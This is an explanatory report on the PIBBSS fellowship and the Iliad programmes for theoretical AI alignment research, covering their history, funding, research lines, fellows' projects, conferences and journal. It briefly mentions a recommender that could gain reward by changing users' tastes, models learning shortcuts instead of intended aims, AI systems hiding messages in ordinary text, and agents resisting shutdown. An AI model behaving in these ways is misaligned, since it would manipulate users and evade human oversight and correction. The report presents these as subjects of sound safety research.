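# PIBBSS and Iliad: training researchers for theoretical AI alignment

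## What theoretical alignment research is, and how the two programmes began

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds alignment research, describes the goal as systems that are "beneficial, reliable and remain under human control at every step". The problem arises because developers train these systems instead of writing out their aims line by line. They adjust the parameters of a neural network, which may number in the billions, until the network does well on a set of examples, and then have to find out or predict what it will do in situations the examples did not cover.

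PIBBSS and Iliad train researchers to work on this problem, and both lean towards theory. PIBBSS is a fellowship that has paired scientists and scholars from other fields with mentors in AI safety since 2022. Iliad began in 2024 with a conference on the mathematics of alignment and now also runs a course and a fellowship.

Experimental alignment research starts from a trained model. A researcher might test the model, look for the computations inside it (interpretability), or change the training and measure what happens. Theoretical research relies mainly on mathematics and conceptual analysis. A theorist might ask which of two networks a learning process will tend to produce when both fit the same data, or what an agent would have to be like to accept correction. Iliad says students on its month-long course should expect "more math and less coding" than on ARENA, a course in the engineering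 side of alignment research.

The usual argument for theory is that the systems people worry about most do not exist yet, so nobody can run experiments on them. Findings about today's models may not apply to future ones, but a theorem about all learners or all agents would, provided its assumptions hold. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) draws a parallel with the Industrial Revolution, when preventing steam engine disasters required a scientific understanding of how the engines worked.

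Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, commented on Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) that theory by itself is badly placed to know what to work on next, or whether it is making progress. Ammann had seen intriguing theoretical projects come to nothing because, without contact with experiments, researchers were not forced to turn abstract ideas into testable claims. Lucas Teixeira, who by then ran research at PIBBSS, preferred quick trials on present-day models to the older approach of moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that history supported this view, finding it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work as dependent on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira replied that it would be surprising if Carnot, who studied the steam engine, and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial advances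 around them. Both agreed that theory needs evidence at some point, but they differed over how early and how directly it should come in.

### The main lines of research

*Announcing ILIAD* (2024), the call for the first ILIAD conference, listed workshop tracks on agent foundations, causal incentives, computational mechanics and singular learning theory. It also listed Vanessa Kosoy, author of the learning-theoretic agenda, as a speaker. These five lines of work recur at both programmes.

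Agent foundations is the study of what agents, goals and rational choice are, in terms that should hold for any sufficiently capable system. It draws on decision theory, logic, game theory and theoretical economics. One of its open problems is embedded agency, which arises because a real AI system runs on hardware that its own actions can alter, whereas textbooks treat the decision-maker as separate from the world it reasons about.

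Researchers who study causal incentives, including Tom Everitt, who led the conference track, draw an agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They use the diagram to work out what the agent has reason to influence. For example, if a recommendation system can get more reward by changing its users' tastes than by serving them, researchers can see this in the diagram before anyone builds the system.

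James Crutchfield pioneered computational mechanics in physics. The theory concerns how well a random process can be predicted, and how much about the past a predictor must track to predict it that well. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Daniel Filan (2024) interviewed the two founders of Simplex, an organisation that applies the theory to neural networks. An ideal predictor's beliefs often trace out a fractal as they change, and a researcher can look for the same shape inside a trained network.

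Singular learning theory is a statistical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about twenty years. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, says in Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that its assumptions are weak enough to give non-trivial results about neural networks, which classical learning theory has struggled to produce. Hoogland's research group, Timaeus, applies the theory to alignment. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Iliad's executive director, describes the approaches of Timaeus and Simplex as "fundamental science", each using a mathematical framework inherited from a founding figure.

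Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a theory of alignment from the mathematics of learning, which studies how much data a learner needs and what can be guaranteed about its later performance. *Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course*, by Gergely and Kōshin, outlines a path for students from classical learning theory to embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism. Infra-Bayesianism is a way for an agent to reason when none of its hypotheses is big enough to contain the real world. The agent uses a set of probability distributions where an ordinary Bayesian would use a single one, and plans for the worst case in that set.

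### A worked example from singular learning theory

Suppose two models compete to explain the same n data points. Singular learning theory gives each a free energy, which is a score for how badly the model accounts for the data when one averages over all its parameter settings. Lower is better. For large n the score is roughly

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss (the average error per data point at the best parameter setting), λ measures the model's effective complexity, and log is the natural logarithm.

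The value of λ depends on how much room there is around the best setting. As ε shrinks, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum falls roughly as ε to the power λ. In a regular model, λ is always half the number of parameters. With two parameters, w1 and w2, the excess loss near the optimum is approximately w1² + w2², so the region is a disc of area πε and λ = 1. In a singular model whose excess loss is w1²w2², the loss is at its minimum whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. The region around the cross shrinks only about as fast as the square root of ε, which gives λ = 1/2. If both parameters range from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.0001, the region around the cross has an area of about 0.22, some 700 times the disc's area of about 0.0003.

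At n = 10,000, log n is about 9.2, so the complexity penalty is about 9.2 for the regular model and 4.6 for the singular one. The formula omits a smaller term in log log n, which would widen the gap here. At equal loss, the singular model is favoured by about 100 to 1 on the leading terms, even though both models have two parameters and would receive the same penalty if it were based on parameter count.

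A better fit can overturn this. Suppose the regular model's loss is lower by 0.001 per data point. At 1,000 points, the better fit lowers its free energy by 1 unit, but the singular model's smaller penalty gives it an advantage of about 3.5 units, so the singular model is still favoured. At 10,000 points, the better fit lowers the regular model's free energy by 10 units, which outweighs the singular model's advantage of 4.6, so the regular model is favoured. The switch happens at around 4,200 points. *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a written dialogue, also discusses how the favoured solution switches from one kind to another past a critical number of data points.

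Alignment researchers are interested in solutions that behave alike on the training data but differently elsewhere. One might pursue the aim the developers intended, and another a shortcut that scored equally well in training. A theory that predicts which solution the data favour, and when that changes, would give developers information they cannot get by testing on more of the same examples.

The formula, however, describes an idealised Bayesian learner that weighs every parameter setting at once, while developers train networks through a long series of small adjustments. Nobody can work out λ by hand for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Experiments are needed to test whether the theory still holds under those conditions. Murfet and colleagues at Timaeus reported that in 2024 they published a series of papers verifying key predictions of the theory,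 and scaled their main techniques to models with billions of parameters. That is good evidence that the mathematics describes something real in networks, but it doesn't settle whether researchers can use the theory to make a model safer, which is a harder task.

### From a summer fellowship to two organisations

PIBBSS began in 2021, and its name stands for "Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems". The call for its first fellowship, held in summer 2022, invited evolutionary biologists, linguists, legal theorists and physicists, among others, to spend ten to twelve weeks on a project connecting their own field with AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, supported the fellowship. According to *Announcing the 2023 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* (Ammann and Nesic, 2023), twenty fellows took part.

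Nora Ammann led the organisation until mid-2024, then left for the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Her *New Executive Team & Board* (2024) named two successors, Teixeira for research and Dušan Nešić for operations. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel moved to a new board.

The first ILIAD conference opened in Berkeley, California, on 28 August 2024, eight weeks after that announcement. Iliad became an organisation later, and in an advertisement for teaching staff, Iliad (2026) says it started in May 2025 and has 15 to 20 full-time staff. A second conference, called ODYSSEY, followed in August 2025, and Timaeus listed PIBBSS as one of the partners. When PIBBSS and Iliad set up a programme together, they already shared a board member and had partnered on a conference.

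That programme was a six-week research residency in London, from 5 January to 13 February 2026, for people with a doctorate or similar experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. The hosts were based at LISA, an office that many AI safety groups share. In their joint call, PIBBSS and Iliad asked each resident to finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would then help submit to outside funders in the hope of securing a further 6 to 24 months of funding. The residency was a pilot, and Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* (2026) presents two programmes as its successors. The Iliad Intensive, a taught course, began in April 2026. The Iliad Fellowship, three months of research under a mentor, began in June in collaboration with PIBBSS's parent organisation.

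By then the parent had a new name, Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. The change seems to have happened in stages. A charity called Principles of Intelligence was receiving grants on PIBBSS's behalf in 2025, but the call for the residency, which had a deadline of 2 November 2025, still used the old name. By early January 2026 PrincInt was advertising itself as "formerly PIBBSS". Both names are in use because the summer fellowship kept the old one. PrincInt has also taken on its own research. In spring 2026 it was hiring engineers and scientists for an interpretability team, and it listed Iliad's programmes as those of a partner.

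Philanthropy pays for PrincInt. In early 2026, its home page listed Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation as funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn, lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS. Of this, $994,000 was a matching pledge, payable only as other donors gave. The backing was narrow, with $1,002,000 of the total coming from one of the round's three panels of evaluators and $12,000 from another.

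Iliad, also a nonprofit, does not appear in that list. It relies at least partly on grants, since it advertised in mid-2026 for a coordinator to write applications and keep its "funding pipeline healthy". The advertisement does not name the donors.

PrincInt holds that alignment research lacks experts from other fields, people who have spent years studying brains, ecosystems, markets or law and can apply what they have learned about intelligent behaviour. Iliad's organisers hold that alignment needs a mathematical community, with its own conferences, courses and journal, before its theory can mature. Even if both are right, training programmes may already be producing more researchers than there are paid positions in theory. Iliad's course took about 16 people in April 2026 and about 37 in August, and its organisers hope to run two cohorts every month in 2027, one in London and one in the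 San Francisco Bay Area.

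## The case for bringing in researchers from other sciences

Alignment researchers can't yet study the AI systems that worry them most, but they can study other systems that behave intelligently. Brains pursue goals, army ants hunt as a colony, and courts and markets coordinate people who want different things. Scientists and scholars have spent careers studying these systems, and PIBBSS's organisers think some of that knowledge will help with artificial ones.

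In a review of the 2023 programme, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić (2024) gave two reasons for running it. The first was that many fields beyond computer science have insights and methods that would help reduce the risks from AI, and some may be critical. The second was that, as far as they knew, no other programme aimed to give people from those fields a way into technical AI safety research. PIBBSS had argued in its review of the 2022 programme that such work is neglected because the disciplines are so far apart. A biologist who has never read about AI risk can't tell which parts of biology matter to it, and an alignment researcher rarely knows enough biology to ask. The organisers were still "skeptical of 'interdisciplinary for the sake of it'". They wanted a specific reason for borrowing each idea, and close attention to how natural systems and AI systems differ.

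A neuroscientist could be useful to alignment because some of what is true of brains is also true of neural networks. A neuroscientist could also be useful simply as a well-trained scientist who learns a new subject quickly and does good work in it, using very little neuroscience. PIBBSS would welcome either, but only the first would show that other sciences have knowledge that alignment lacks.

### From application to symposium

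Applicants send a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words. They don't need a project, because the interviews are partly for developing one and finding a mentor to supervise it. In 2022, 121 people applied. The organisers set work tasks for about 60 of them and interviewed about 40, and 20 became fellows. By 2024, board members, alumni and mentors were reading the applications, and the mentors made the final decisions.

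In the first two years, fellows joined a reading group on AI risk before the programme began, which lasted six weeks in 2022. The fellowship then opened with a retreat, which in 2022 included lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning and sessions on telling good analogies from bad ones. For the next three months, each fellow worked on a project, usually with one mentor, and heard talks by visiting researchers. A few fellows in 2023 had no mentor. The organisers allowed this when they liked the proposed research and trusted the fellow to work alone, partly because experienced mentors are scarce.

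The 2022 fellows mostly worked apart, though they could use an office in Prague. They made more progress than they wrote up, so in 2023 the organisers asked each fellow for reports at the start, middle and end. These covered the goal, the plan, what might make the project fail and what the fellow had done so far. The organisers also added a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors, and brought everyone to Prague for the last six weeks.

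In 2024 the whole fellowship moved to LISA in London, and PIBBSS hired Clem von Stengel as director to run it. The programme had no closing retreat because the budget was tight, and the organisers later regretted not having one. Fellows with little research experience had struggled in 2022. The 2023 fellows had about three more years of research experience on average, and the 2024 fellows were more senior still.

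For 2025, PIBBSS added a track on cooperation between AI systems, with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation. That April, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $1,686,290 for the fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025).

The summer 2026 fellowship ran in London from June to September, and PrincInt advertised pay of $4,000 a month plus help with housing. PIBBSS (2026) then announced a first winter cohort of about 20, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Its fellows get $3,000 a month, accommodation, a return flight, and lunch and dinner at the office on workdays. The programme again includes a closing retreat. Both calls were mainly for people with a doctorate or close to one, though PIBBSS accepts equivalent experience.

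### Which ideas carried over

The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress on promising research. The breakdown by project type is the most instructive part of their review.

Half of the 18 projects were conceptual. Four were in agent foundations, three were on complex adaptive systems, and two were on minds and brains. About half of these nine gained what the organisers called research momentum. Five other projects tried to bring ideas from fields such as cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to the alignment of machine-learning systems. Their results were more mixed, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards. The ones that went well mostly belonged to fellows who already knew machine learning. (The remaining four projects were on the ethics of machine learning or were experimental.)

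The organisers attributed this to vocabulary. A philosopher of rational choice and a researcher in agent foundations already share most of their terms and many of their questions, so the fellowship only had to steer the philosopher towards the questions that matter for alignment. An evolutionary biologist who turns to neural networks first has to decide which biological concepts correspond to which parts of training. Natural selection acts on a population of organisms that vary and reproduce, while training usually changes a single network in small steps. It isn't obvious whether the network should count as an organism, a lineage or something else, and the biologist can't apply results about selection until that is decided.

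The people who ran the projects made this judgement about only a handful of them, and "momentum" is a weak standard. But the explanation is believable, and it is awkward for PIBBSS. The organisers accepted that conceptual work helps alignment mostly indirectly, by improving foresight about how AI systems will behave or by contributing to later research. Yet knowledge of another science was least sufficient by itself in the projects closest to practical alignment. PIBBSS responded by planning more teaching in machine learning and by giving more weight to machine learning experience when applicants proposed such projects.

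### What fellows worked on

Gabriel Weil, a law professor in the 2023 cohort, applied legal tools almost unchanged. Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. That incentive fails when the harm is so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. In a paper, Weil proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless, and punitive damages, which exceed the harm done.

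Suppose releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The expected cost is $1 million, and no lawsuit could recover the loss afterwards. Suppose the release also carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a smaller accident that the developer could pay for. If a court added $100 million in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer's expected bill would rise by $1 million, giving it a reason to consider the larger risk before release. The scheme works only if courts can estimate very small probabilities and the smaller accidents come first.

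Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 fellowship from biomedical research and worked on sparse autoencoders, interpretability tools that break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. If two features were independent and each was active on 1% of words, they would coincide on about one word in 10,000. Clarke found that features are not independent and that their co-occurrence is heavy-tailed, meaning a few combinations appear far more often than the rest. A researcher who reads features one at a time could therefore miss information that several of them carry together. PIBBSS lists Clarke's write-up, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. The organisers credited his scientific training with bringing rigour to the work, a benefit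 that good scientists from other fields could also bring.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory. The theory's free-energy formula, nL + λ log n, leaves out a constant term. This term stops mattering as the number of data points grows, but it can determine which model is favored when data are limited. In the earlier example with 1,000 points, the singular model was ahead by about 2.5 units, so a difference of 3 units between the two models' constants could reverse the result.

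In a regular model, the constant depends on the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how well the data distinguish nearby parameter settings. At the best settings of a singular model, some changes to the parameters leave the model's behaviour the same, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. The zero determinant also affects the Jeffreys prior, a standard way to spread initial belief over the settings. This prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it gives those settings no weight. Liokumovich derived the missing terms for singular models and extended the Jeffreys prior to them. PIBBSS thought Liokumovich might not have moved into alignment without the fellowship.

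Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, tested how well the same theory, which assumes an idealised Bayesian learner, describes training by small random steps. Corlouer simulated such training on models with one or two parameters. The results agreed with the theory when training moved from a regular region into a singular one. In other runs, training seemed to get stuck in a singular region, and there the results appeared to conflict with the theory. Models this small can't settle what happens in a large network, but they show where the theory might fail.

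Researchers have also brought some ideas from the social sciences into AI research. Aron Vallinder, mentored by Edward Hughes, studied how norms of cooperation evolve in populations of language-model agents that play economic games, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025). AAMAS, a conference on systems of many agents, accepted the work as an extended abstract. Matching the theory to AI systems was easier here because the theory of cultural evolution is already about agents who learn from one another, and Vallinder could build a population that fitted it. The organisers noted that the project fitted research Vallinder was already doing, so the fellowship may have made less difference in this case.

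In a 2023 decision theory project, Martín Soto sought an algorithm that would make an agent updateless about mathematical facts, meaning that it would act on the policy it would have chosen before learning them. The resulting algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones. Soto also identified which of those properties conflict with one another.

### How good is the evidence?

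The organisers believed that 12 of the 20 fellows in 2022 would have done something significantly different without the fellowship. Sixteen of the 20 had arrived with little or no technical exposure to AI risk, so most of them plausibly learned a good deal. The organisers conceded that it was largely too early to tell whether the fellows would stay in the field.

Mentors were positive about the fellowship. Ten of the 14 mentors in 2022 answered a survey. Six said the fellowship had been a better use of their time than the alternative, and two said it had been equally good. The 2023 cohort had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and its published review relies on anonymous comments instead of counts. One mentor gave a fellow a 20% chance of surpassing everyone else in AI alignment. In 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they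 were somewhat or pretty likely to want to mentor again. Mentors had helped to choose their fellows, which probably led them to rate them more generously. But they also had other research to do, and most of the 2024 mentors said the fellowship had been more useful than their usual work.

None of this evidence includes a comparison group. People who already have a doctorate and apply for an AI safety fellowship may well find another way into the field. PIBBSS could roughly estimate the fellowship's effect by following up applicants who were interviewed but did not become fellows (about 20 in 2022). The organisers wrote a longer internal report in 2023 and offered the full 2024 review to funders, so outsiders have seen only part of the evidence.

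The lack of published work was an early complaint. The 2022 review praised several projects without linking to them, and a reader asked why. The organisers replied that some fellows had submitted papers, others were still working, and some projects were meant mainly to inform a mentor's research. They also wanted fellows and mentors to decide what to publish, and offered a more detailed report to anyone evaluating the projects. One team had already posted two updates. These explanations are reasonable for a programme a few months old, and the review itself listed output as a main failing. In 2023, all but one of the 18 fellows submitted written work, and Ammann and Nešić were "considerably more excited" about the research. Yet in 2024 Ammann wrote that she had not been entirely happy with PIBBSS's concrete research outputs after its first two years.

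Some alumni have moved into the field. PrincInt's home page in early 2026 featured Jan Kirchner, who went from neuroscience to research at Anthropic, and Agustín Martinez Suñé, a computer scientist who became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. Martinez Suñé's 2024 project combined language models with automated planning to give measurable safety guarantees, and the organisers described a postdoctoral offer as a direct result of the fellowship. Eleni Angelou had a winter 2026 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow, was an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Weil was still a law professor, at Touro University, and had also become a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. PrincInt chose these people to give testimonials, so they are unlikely to be typical.

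The same page lists 73 "alumni placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities", and the call for Cape Town gives the figure as "over 73". The first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total (20, 18 and 12). If the other 23 were the 2025 cohort, 73 is the number of people who had finished the fellowship by then. It would be surprising if all of them had found such posts. The 2024 cohort, for example, included Shaun Raviv, who came to prepare for journalism about AI safety.

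### Ryan Kidd's grant and the replies

Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 and publicly explained why. Kidd drew on experience at MATS, a larger programme that pairs trainees with established alignment researchers for ten weeks. Kidd thought MATS had the better overall mix of research, but that PIBBSS made sense alongside it because it supported basic research that other institutions neglected. Some of that research was unlikely to succeed, but Kidd thought it might become critical if the more practical approaches failed.

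Kidd also hoped that PIBBSS would develop "Connectors", people who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Kidd thought MATS was a poor place to train them, partly because it chose trainees to suit its mentors and partly because it was shorter than the ideal 12 to 24 months. A three-month fellowship is also much shorter than that.

The grant is weak evidence that PIBBSS's research is good. Kidd praised Soto's and Weil's projects but admitted not knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research, and had not examined how PIBBSS selected applicants. The organisers responded by describing their selection process, and said it would need to become more robust if the fellowship grew.

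Ryan Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might drift towards mainstream interpretability and stop being a home for "weird ideas". Teixeira favoured quick trials on present-day models, but replied in Kidd's comment thread that the fellowship should not be limited to one person's taste. Teixeira explained that PIBBSS meant the summer fellowship to take more varied bets than its separate programme for longer-term affiliates, where Teixeira's own preferences counted for more. Ammann wanted 10 to 15% of fellows to do empirical machine learning, and thought something essential might be lost above 20%. A mentor who worked on interpretability argued for 10 to 20%, because theorists and experimenters learn from each other. The mentor also argued that PIBBSS could take people with unusual backgrounds whom more selective programmes would turn down.

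The 2024 projects suggest that Kidd was partly right. Seven of the 12 dealt with language models or the training of neural networks, and the organisers reported more engagement with present-day systems than the year before. But only Clarke's was about sparse autoencoders, and several of the seven brought in ideas from other fields, including cultural evolution and computational neuroscience. That work still looks like what PIBBSS was set up to do.

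Another commenter doubted that basic theory would matter even in the difficult scenarios Kidd had in mind. The commenter argued that if AI improves gradually, developers will use easier methods that depend on gradual progress, and those will probably work. If it improves suddenly, developers will probably have used the same methods, which will then fail. To change this, theorists would have to persuade the leading companies to stop, or find a method so good that developers would choose it even if progress were gradual, and the commenter thought both unlikely. Kidd replied that the speed of the change mattered less than other questions, such as how much time remained before very capable AI arrived. Kidd thought theory would be most useful if progress stalled for a while, or if people had to oversee alignment research done by AI systems. The commenter found the need for oversight the most persuasive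 argument for theoretical work, since the people overseeing that research will need to know enough theory to tell whether it is right.

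## The case for a mathematical community with its own conference and courses

Much of the early work on alignment appeared on internet forums, mainly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Far more alignment and safety work now comes from AI companies and machine learning conferences, and it focuses heavily on near-term problems that researchers can study by experiment. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Iliad (2025) accepted that there were good reasons for this, since researchers can use capable models to guide and test theory, but argued that abstract, mathematical and long-term work still lacked a good venue.

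According to the Alignment Journal, a publication that grew out of Iliad's conferences, traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, while machine learning conferences overvalue short-term gains in model capabilities. A forum post reaches readers at once, but an expert may never check its proofs unless the post becomes very popular.

Academics and alignment researchers also distrust each other. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent known results, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow and avoid the hard problems. Iliad's organisers saw truth in both complaints and wanted one venue with the careful review of a good journal and the speed of a forum. They pointed to game theory and cybernetics, which they said had benefited from an early conference followed by a journal. This is weak evidence, because people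 forget the fields that founded a journal and then faded. A better test is whether researchers submit good papers once a venue exists.

### Three conferences in Berkeley

About 120 people came to the first ILIAD conference, which ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. It was an unconference, where participants could propose and lead sessions themselves, for example to work through a half-finished proof with others. ILIAD also ran organised sessions and workshop tracks for people who found that much freedom daunting. Daniel Herrmann, the philosopher who was a PIBBSS fellow in 2022, led the track on agent foundations. Tickets were free, and the organisers had many more applicants than places.

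The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place at Lighthaven from 25 to 29 August 2025 and drew more than 100 people. Iliad kept the unconference format but offered featured talks to authors whose papers had passed a first round of peer review (Iliad, 2025, *Announcing ILIAD2*). The third, ILIAD III: AENEID, was scheduled for 3 to 7 August 2026, and Iliad expected 150 to 200 people.

### The Proceedings and the Alignment Journal

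Iliad took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The organisers asked each person who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers were new to running peer review, had other priorities, and struggled to hold every paper to the same standard. Their main worry had been getting too few papers, but enough came in, and they thought the overall quality was good.

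For ODYSSEY, Iliad set a deadline of 25 June 2025 and aimed to finish reviewing within two months. It offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not the reviewer liked the paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract" describing what the paper does, where it is weak and who should read it. Journals usually reveal only that they accepted a paper, so readers don't see most of what the reviewers learned. Iliad also planned to post submissions publicly and let anyone send in a review.

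The organisers accepted papers for the second issue and later released three reviewer abstracts as samples. They had feared that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. According to the Alignment Journal, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but replied slowly after the conference. Since ODYSSEY opened exactly two months after the deadline, at least some papers must have missed the target. By April 2026 the organisers had not paid the reviewers.

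One of the accepted papers, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), is about how far neural networks can be explained. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible inputs and four outputs, and each output is independently negative half the time. About 62 inputs should make all four outputs negative, and the chance that none does is roughly one in 10^28. Anyone who found a network in which none did would suspect a reason. The Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory, has conjectured that networks of logic gates with a comparably rare property always have such a reason. More exactly, a fast algorithm could confirm the property from a short hint in any network that has it, but would accept no hint for 99% of random networks. The paper proposes the same conjecture for neural networks and leaves open whether it is true.

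The calculation works only if a random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. The paper shows that very wide networks do this exactly when the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, averages about 0.4, so two inputs that are uncorrelated at one layer have a correlation of about 0.32 at the next. Subtracting that average from ReLU's output fixes this. The anonymous reviewer called the result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but a useful one. This assessment can help readers decide whether to study the paper.

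In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel published *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, which announced a permanent journal. They hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. Under one proposed pay scale, a reviewer would earn $1,500 for an excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with a reviewer abstract. They thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

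By about September 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, and its advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. PrincInt is the journal's legal sponsor, and the journal describes Iliad as another PrincInt project.

The editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, an impossibility proof, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They also want more negative results. They turn away benchmark papers, as well as interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. For now they are unlikely to review work in cognitive science, which excludes some of the people PIBBSS recruits. When a reader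 asked about very speculative philosophy, an organiser replied that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new technical journal. The journal now welcomes moral philosophy, but some of the abstract work that Iliad described as homeless will probably stay on the forums.

### What the Intensive teaches

Iliad selects people by "estimated mathematical strength" for both the Intensive and the fellowship, which succeeded its residency with PIBBSS. It admitted 16 of 40 applicants to the April 2026 Intensive. Iliad told one prospective applicant, who had taken undergraduate courses in calculus and probability and was teaching themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough in April, though the standard might rise. The fellowship is more selective. Like the residency, it is aimed at people at doctoral level but doesn't require a doctorate.

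The April course ran from 10am to 6pm, five days a week for four weeks, with a new topic each day. Three days introduced alignment, including what AI companies do about it now. Five covered learning, starting with why neural networks do better than classical theory predicted, then singular learning theory and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Four days covered interpretability, and five covered agents and their goals. The last three covered safety guarantees and their limits, such as messages an AI system could hide inside ordinary text.

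Students attended lectures, read papers, solved mathematical exercises and wrote code. On the reinforcement learning day, they could either prove theorems or do the programming exercises from ARENA, the alignment engineering course.

Iliad (2026) then released the course materials, which about 20 people helped develop. The materials include lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions. Most participants liked the course and would recommend it, but Iliad acknowledged that the teaching was uneven and that some participants were not convinced by the choice of topics.

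One argument in the materials uses the example of an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the agent owns A and will pay $1 to swap what it has for anything it prefers. A trader offers C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A again, $3 poorer. According to the materials, it follows that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function, which gives each option a score, and chose the option with the highest score. If that is right, theorists can predict something about very capable agents before anyone builds one.

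A commenter who had written a critique of such arguments was surprised to see this one in the course, and said that Kosoy had called it a weak version of the case. The usual objection is that an agent can avoid these losses while leaving some options unranked. Suppose an agent prefers $11 to $10 but has no preference between a painting and either sum. Scores can't describe this, because the painting would have to score the same as both sums, which would make the two sums equal. The agent could lose $1 by swapping $11 for the painting and then the painting for $10, but it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up.

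The difference matters for alignment because some researchers hope to build agents with no preference between being shut down sooner or later. Such an agent would have little reason to resist shutdown, but the plan would be much harder to carry out if every capable agent had to rank all its options. Another day of the course does cover what happens without the standard assumptions about preferences, so students had what they needed to question the argument.

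### The fellowship and its results so far

Iliad scheduled three Intensives and four fellowships to start in the last four months of 2026. *Announcing Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships* (Iliad, 2026) says that the last three fellowships were justified by the number and quality of applicants, and that "timelines are short", meaning that very capable AI may arrive soon.

| Programme | Place | Dates |
|---|---|---|
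| September Intensive | London | 7 September to 2 October |
| October Intensive | Berkeley | 5 to 30 October |
| November Intensive | London | 2 to 27 November |
| Fall Fellowship | London | 7 September to 4 December |
| October Fellowship | London or San Francisco Bay Area | 11 weeks from 5 October |
| November Fellowship | London or San Francisco Bay Area | 2 November to 5 February 2027 |
| December Fellowship | London or San Francisco Bay Area | 1 December to 5 March 2027 |

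Each Intensive provides $5,000 for travel and housing, and the Fall Fellowship pays $6,000 a month. Fall fellows could attend the September Intensive's lectures.

Iliad has not published what its fellows have produced or where they have gone next. The first fellowship ended only in August 2026, so there would be little to report yet. But Iliad had already scheduled four more cohorts by then, so it can't have based that decision on how the first fellows' careers turned out.

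### Is the theory useful to people who train models?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued at a workshop in March 2026 that many theoretical proposals are disconnected from how developers train and deploy modern AI systems. The research organisation FAR.AI, which held the workshop, summarised the talk in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). In Shah's view, theory is most useful when it addresses topics practitioners care about, makes predictions they can test and offers concrete solutions. It should also account for how much computing power a proposal needs and how hard it is to implement.

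Some of the work at ODYSSEY would probably not meet this standard. One accepted paper models how an AI system divides limited capacity between general and task-specific skills. It predicts that general skills appear abruptly above a certain size, which seems useful for developers to know. But the reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, noted that the model doesn't include any learning and that its practical implications were still unclear.

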